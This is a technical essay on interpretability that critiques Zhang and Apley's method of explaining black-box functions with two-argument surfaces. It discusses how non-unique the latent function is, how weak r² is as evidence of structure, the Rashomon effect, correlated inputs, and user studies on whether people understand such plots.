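The ratio can also show whether h is a sum on some scale, a property that doesn't depend on the scale used for h. If h has two inputs and its slopes are never zero, it is a sum on some scale exactly when the ratio is a function of one input times a function of the other. The ratio x3/x2 has this form, but the ratio for h = x2 + x3 + x2x3², which is (1 + x3²)/(1 + 2x2x3), does not.

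For the harmonic wave, x1 sin(2πx3/x2 + x4), Zhang and Apley see little interaction between the phase and the remaining latent function in their second plot, and take this to suggest an additive structure. The network could equally have learned the exponential of the sum 2πx3/x2 + x4, and the plot would then have shown a product. The structure of f implies only that the two terms add on some scale.

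Replacing h by φ(h) preserves its level sets when φ is strictly monotone, but some other valid replacements do not. In the wave example, replacing h by sin h merges distinct level sets of h. The function f determines which settings of the other inputs give the same curve in x_j, but a valid h may still assign those settings different values. If two continuous latent functions each assign one value to each curve and different values to different curves, they have the same level sets. Each is then a one-to-one continuous function of the other on an interval, so it is a strictly monotone rescaling of the other.

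Where g does not change with h, even the level sets of h are arbitrary. For example, the function x1·max(0, x2 + x3 − 1) on [0,1]^3 is zero on the half of the (x2, x3) square where x2 + x3 ≤ 1. On that half, h can vary freely among the values for which g is zero.

An analyst can fix the choice of h by convention. If the value of f at x_j = c identifies the whole curve of f against x_j, setting h(rest) = f(c, rest) gives h the units of f, and everyone who uses the same c gets the same plots. An interaction in the plot of h then means that the inputs interact in f when x_j = c, and it may disappear for another c. For f = (x2 + x3)^x1 on [1,2]^3, c = 1 gives h = x2 + x3, which has no interaction, while c = 2 gives h = (x2 + x3)^2, which has one.

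### When is a good fit evidence of structure?

According to Zhang and Apley's theorem, every continuous function has a close fit. If this were true, we could learn nothing about a particular black box from the existence of a close fit. We also learn nothing from the existence of a fit with a high test r², because the weaker guarantee for mean error implies that, with an unrestricted h, some coded pair (g, h) reaches 99% on any continuous function.

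We can write this as a rule for updating odds. The odds that f comes from a mechanism with this structure, rather than from one without it, are multiplied by

P(good fit | structure) / P(good fit | no structure)

If h can be anything, both probabilities are 1 and the odds stay the same. Limiting h makes the denominator smaller.

How strongly an exact fit supports a nested mechanism depends on how many values h can take. If h and all the inputs and outputs must be 0 or 1, a random function has the fully nested form in a given order 34% of the time with three inputs and 0.8% of the time with four. An exact fit then multiplies the odds of a nested mechanism by about 3 with three inputs and by 126 with four. If h could take a different value for every setting of the other inputs, every function would fit exactly, so an exact fit would leave the odds unchanged.

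A good fit with a simple h still doesn't show that the structure is exact. Pólya and Szegő's function xy + yz + zx has no exact two-argument form, whichever input we isolate. Isolate z, let h = x + y, and write the function as

xy + z·h

The only part that isn't a function of z and h is xy. The best g replaces it with its average over all pairs (x, y) with the same sum. If the inputs are independent and uniform on [0,1], this leaves an error variance of 1/540, compared with a total variance of 13/48. So r² is 99.3%, even though h is just x + y. The fit is good evidence that the function is close to one with this structure, which may be all the analyst needs.

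The score also has to be higher than that of simpler models. A linear model explains 92.3% of the variance of Pólya and Szegő's function, and 96.4% of the variance of x1x2x3 on [1,2]^3, even though the latter is a pure product. A score of 96% on that product would therefore be no evidence that the inputs interact.

Steepness is a poor measure of a fit's complexity because rescaling h changes it. The number of times g switches between rising and falling as h increases is a better measure, because no strictly monotone rescaling of h changes it. The surface for x1x2x3 has no such switches, while the 10 by 10 grid code for x1x2 + (1 − x1)x3 produces a sawtooth with ten teeth along one edge.

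An interpreter can also test the fit directly by finding distant settings of the other inputs that have the same fitted h and comparing f as a function of x_j at each. With the grid code, (x2, x3) = (0.73, 0.28) and (0.05, 0.30) can both have h = 27, because x3 = 0.30 lies in a gap where h climbs from 20 to 30. At x1 = 1, f is 0.73 at the first setting and 0.05 at the second. A single pair of points can therefore reveal a large error in a fit with an r² of 98.9%.

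### Did some input always work?

Two of Zhang and Apley's points don't depend on the false theorem, and both are worth testing. In each of their real examples, the decomposition worked for at least one choice of x_j. In any new case, r² on test data measures how well the decomposition fits.

Their article doesn't say how many functions they considered. The formulas in its main text all have the fitted form at least approximately, so only the surrogate models in the supplement are evidence of how often the method works. If there had been ten such models, drawn at random from the black boxes that engineers use, a method that fails on 26% of those black boxes would still have succeeded on all ten about one time in twenty.

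As for the check, they ask for an "acceptably high" r² without giving a threshold. Consider x1x2 + (1 − x1)x3 again, where every fit is wrong by at least a quarter of the range somewhere. Isolate x2 and let h = x1 + 2(1 − x1)x3. Then

f = h/2 + x1(x2 − 1/2)

and the best g replaces x1 by its average at the given h. With independent, uniform inputs, r² is 93.2%, compared with 75% for a linear model. Some analysts would accept that score.

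Even much higher scores guarantee little about individual points. Errors larger than half a standard deviation could fill up to 0.8% of the box at an r² of 99.8%, and up to 27% at 93.2%.

Chang, Tan and colleagues (2020), in *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?*, found the same problem in additive models fitted to real data. Using records of 6,172 defendants in Florida, they compared two versions of one algorithm for predicting reoffending, one of which concentrates on fewer inputs. The sparser model's loss was only 0.49% higher overall, but 6.48% higher for the 31 Asian defendants. These 31 people make up half a per cent of the data, so their extra loss of 0.03 adds only about 0.00015 to an average loss of 0.59. On census data, the sparser model's loss was 5.27% higher overall and 19.05% higher for a group of 271 people.

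Because the analyst can evaluate a black-box function f anywhere, they have less reason to rely on an average such as r² alone. They can use an optimiser to search for the point where the fit is worst and report the largest error it finds alongside r². The search may miss the worst point, so this error is a lower bound on the maximum error.

### When several inputs fit equally well

If several choices of isolated input give a high r², Zhang and Apley let the user rely on any or all of the plots. This is safe when the fits are exact, because they all describe the same f. It is also nearly safe for the borehole function. The top surface may show either the difference between the two heads or the radius of the borehole, but both plots describe nearly the same product.

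Approximate fits can contradict each other. The fit to Pólya and Szegő's function has an r² of 99.3% whether x or z is isolated, because the function is symmetric. An analyst might want to know whether, at z = 0, the output differs between (x, y) = (1, 0) and (1/2, 1/2).

| | (1, 0) | (1/2, 1/2) |
|---|---|---|
| Fit with z isolated | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Fit with x isolated | 0 | 0.29 |
| The function itself | 0 | 0.25 |

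The fit with z isolated gives the same output for the two settings at every z, because x + y is 1 in both. The fit with x isolated gives them different outputs and is nearly right. The two fits have identical scores, so the scores can't show which fit to trust, but two evaluations of f can.

If two fits each leave 1% of the variance unexplained, their root-mean-square difference can be as large as 0.2 standard deviations. Comparing them is an easy way to find inputs where at least one is wrong.

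To learn about the world from data, evaluating the model is not enough. Chang and colleagues show three additive models of the Florida data that have similar accuracy, but race has almost no effect in one and a strong effect in the other two. The three models also differ in whether they associate a longer stay in jail with a higher risk. The existence of many equally accurate models with different structures is called the Rashomon effect. In *Navigating the Rashomon Effect*, Rosenberger, Schröppel and colleagues (2025) trained 92 additive models of bicycle rentals. All had an r² of at least 0.83, but their plots differed in the inputs they included, the number of interactions and the level of detail.

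### Correlated inputs

Zhang and Apley designed the IANN for simulations, where every point in the box is a meaningful input. They warn that the inputs in observational data are often highly correlated, so large parts of the box contain no data. Visualizing a model trained on such data in those parts would make the interpretation unreliable.

The region without data can be almost the whole box. If two inputs on [0,1] always stay within 0.1 of each other, the data occupy 19% of the square. With eight inputs, all within 0.1 of one another, the data occupy less than a millionth of the box. Training points spread over the whole box then fit the IANN mostly to the model's extrapolations, and test r² measures how well the IANN reproduces them.

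Fitting only to realistic points causes a different problem. Suppose f = x1x2x3 and x2 always equals x3 in the data. Then h = x2x3, h = x2² and h = x3² fit equally well, but at x1 = 1, x2 = 1 and x3 = 2 they predict 2, 1 and 4. Their level sets also differ, so although rescaling h preserves its level sets, the data no longer determine them.

The curve in x_j is also doubtful if x_j is correlated with the other inputs, because moving along the curve changes x_j alone. Partial dependence plots have the same weakness. *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2026) advises against them when inputs are highly correlated, and says their assumption of independent inputs often fails in clinical practice. Accumulated local effects plots reduce the problem, but the IANN has no equivalent. An analyst can at least mark which points (x_j, h) on the surface the data reach, and compute r² separately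 for the data and for the whole box.

### Do people understand simple structures better?

The discussion above covers whether a careful reader could draw the right conclusions. Experiments with real readers are less encouraging, though none of the experiments below used a two-argument surface.

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four preregistered experiments with 3,800 participants, who predicted New York apartment prices with the help of a linear model. The model used either two or eight inputs, and participants either saw its coefficients or didn't. Everyone saw the same apartments and the same predictions, so any difference between groups came from how the model was presented.

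In the first experiment, with 1,250 participants, people who saw the two-input model with its coefficients were best at guessing what the model would predict. But they didn't follow its predictions more closely than people who saw the eight-input model as a black box, even though following them would have improved their estimates. The last apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms, and the model, which added $350,000 per bathroom, priced it far too high. Participants who saw the coefficients corrected this mistake less than participants who didn't see them. The second experiment had the same results with lower prices.

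Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that seeing the coefficients put people at a disadvantage because of information overload. In the fourth experiment, this disadvantage essentially disappeared among participants who got a message pointing out that an apartment was unusual. So the model's details seem to have distracted people from those of the apartment. A chain of seven surfaces for eight inputs could easily distract people in the same way.

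More recent studies use curves instead of coefficients. Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, asked 280 people to predict bicycle rentals. About half of them saw the curves of an additive model before they started. Among participants who had to choose whether to use the model, 63.9% of those who had seen the curves chose it, compared with 60.2% of those who hadn't. The average prediction error was 109 rentals with the curves and 116 without. Neither difference was statistically significant, though the study can't rule out a small benefit of the curves. Letting participants adjust the model's predictions by up to 50 rentals had a much larger effect, raising the share who chose the model from 51.1% to 73.9%. The study didn't measure how closely people looked at the curves.

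Rosenberger and colleagues tested whether people do better with plots that suit them. They asked 108 people with management experience to rate additive models of bicycle rentals. An algorithm then selected a model for each of 53 participants based on their ratings, while the other 55 got a random one. The algorithm selected 44 different models, so preferences clearly varied. But when participants wrote down five insights from their model, the average quality was 1.82 out of 6 with a personalised model and 1.88 with a random one. Most of the insights only described the plots.

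One small study compared how well people read curves and surfaces. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) introduces conditionally additive local models (CALMs), which have several curves for an input and use simple rules to choose among them. For bicycle rentals, the hour has one curve for working days and another for days off. Twenty-five participants answered questions about the hour's effect, first using these curves and then using an additive model with heatmaps for pairs of inputs. They got 54% right with the curves and 34% with the heatmaps. The 13 who called themselves advanced or expert got 65.4% and 30.8%.

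The order was the same for everyone, and only the curves came with a warm-up exercise, so the size of the gap is uncertain. The heatmaps also spread the effect of one input over several plots, whereas a two-argument surface shows the effect of x_j in one plot. But to follow any other input through the chain, a reader must combine several surfaces, which is the kind of task participants found hard.

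The study closest to the two-argument form used ICE curves, which are cuts through the surface g along x_j. In *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) tested whether people notice when a plot doesn't contain the answer to their question. Their online experiment had 316 participants and used a neural network that scored applications for a higher credit limit. The plot contained the answer to four of the ten questions about ICE curves. For the other six, such as which two inputs mattered most for an applicant's score, the correct response was "cannot tell from this explanation".

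Without further help, participants recognised only 16.4% of the unanswerable questions. They scored 40.1% overall, which implies that they got about 76% of the answerable ones right. A chatbot that explained the limits of the plot raised recognition to 34.3%. When it also showed an explanation that did answer the question, recognition rose to 60.6%, although participants could no longer use the chatbot during the test. In earlier interviews, some people had treated features of an ICE curve as evidence of an input's importance.

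Readers can make the same mistake with the two-argument surface, and they may also treat the scale of h as meaningful, because the surface doesn't show that it is arbitrary. The chatbot results suggest that a warning in the caption would, on its own, help only some readers.

We also don't know how accurate a surface has to be before people draw the right conclusions from it. An experiment could vary test r² and measure people's understanding. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) uses a similar design with heatmaps that mark the important parts of a curve. It varies how correct the heatmaps are while participants learn to predict how an AI classifies the curves.

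### Should a fitted stand-in explain a black box?

In 2019 Cynthia Rudin argued that when the stakes are high, people should use interpretable models from the start rather than explain black boxes afterwards. Bohlen and colleagues summarise the objection by saying that explanations fitted afterwards are only approximate and add their own uncertainty. Rosenberger and colleagues add that these explanations may not be faithful to the model.

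One objection to explaining a black box f with a two-argument fit F is that the surfaces of F can't explain why f rejected a loan application that F would have accepted. And if F agreed with f closely enough to explain every decision, the lender could use F instead of f.

Interpretable models can be less accurate than black boxes, and *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* gives some idea of how much. The paper's model, called a CALM, uses a black box to find where interactions are weak, then fits its own curves to the data and replaces the black box as the predictor. It was less accurate than the boosted trees of XGBoost on 11 of 14 regression datasets and 4 of 10 classification datasets. For bicycle rentals, the root mean square error was 100 for an additive model, 62 for the CALM and 39 for XGBoost. The loss of accuracy can therefore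 be large or zero, and one has to fit both models to find out.

Replacing the black box with an interpretable model doesn't show which structure to believe, either. The three models of the Florida data are all interpretable, and each plot describes its own model exactly, but the models still differ on the role of race. The apartment experiments also showed that transparency doesn't ensure that people use a model well.

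For a simulation, the argument for replacement is weaker. The engineer wants to understand the simulation itself, which encodes known physics, and often has no other data for training an interpretable model. The IANN can replace the surrogate, but the errors can add up. Suppose the surrogate leaves 1% of the simulation's variance unexplained, and the mean squared difference between the IANN and the surrogate is 0.2% of the simulation's variance. The root mean square errors are 0.1 and 0.045 standard deviations, so the total can reach 0.145, which lowers r² to 97.9%. Training the IANN directly on the simulation would avoid this, but a slow simulation cannot be run 34,000 times, the number of training points used for the borehole function.

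A stand-in is also less risky when the user can check its conclusions. If the surfaces suggest that f is largest at two corners of the input box, the user can test this by evaluating f there and at nearby points. If they suggest that a design is insensitive to daily variation, the engineer can vary the inputs that change daily and see how much f changes. For a decision about one applicant, the stand-in isn't needed, because the analyst can compute that applicant's ICE curves directly from the black box. Claims about the whole input box, such as that f never falls as x_j rises, are harder to check, because no finite number of evaluations can confirm them without further assumptions about f.
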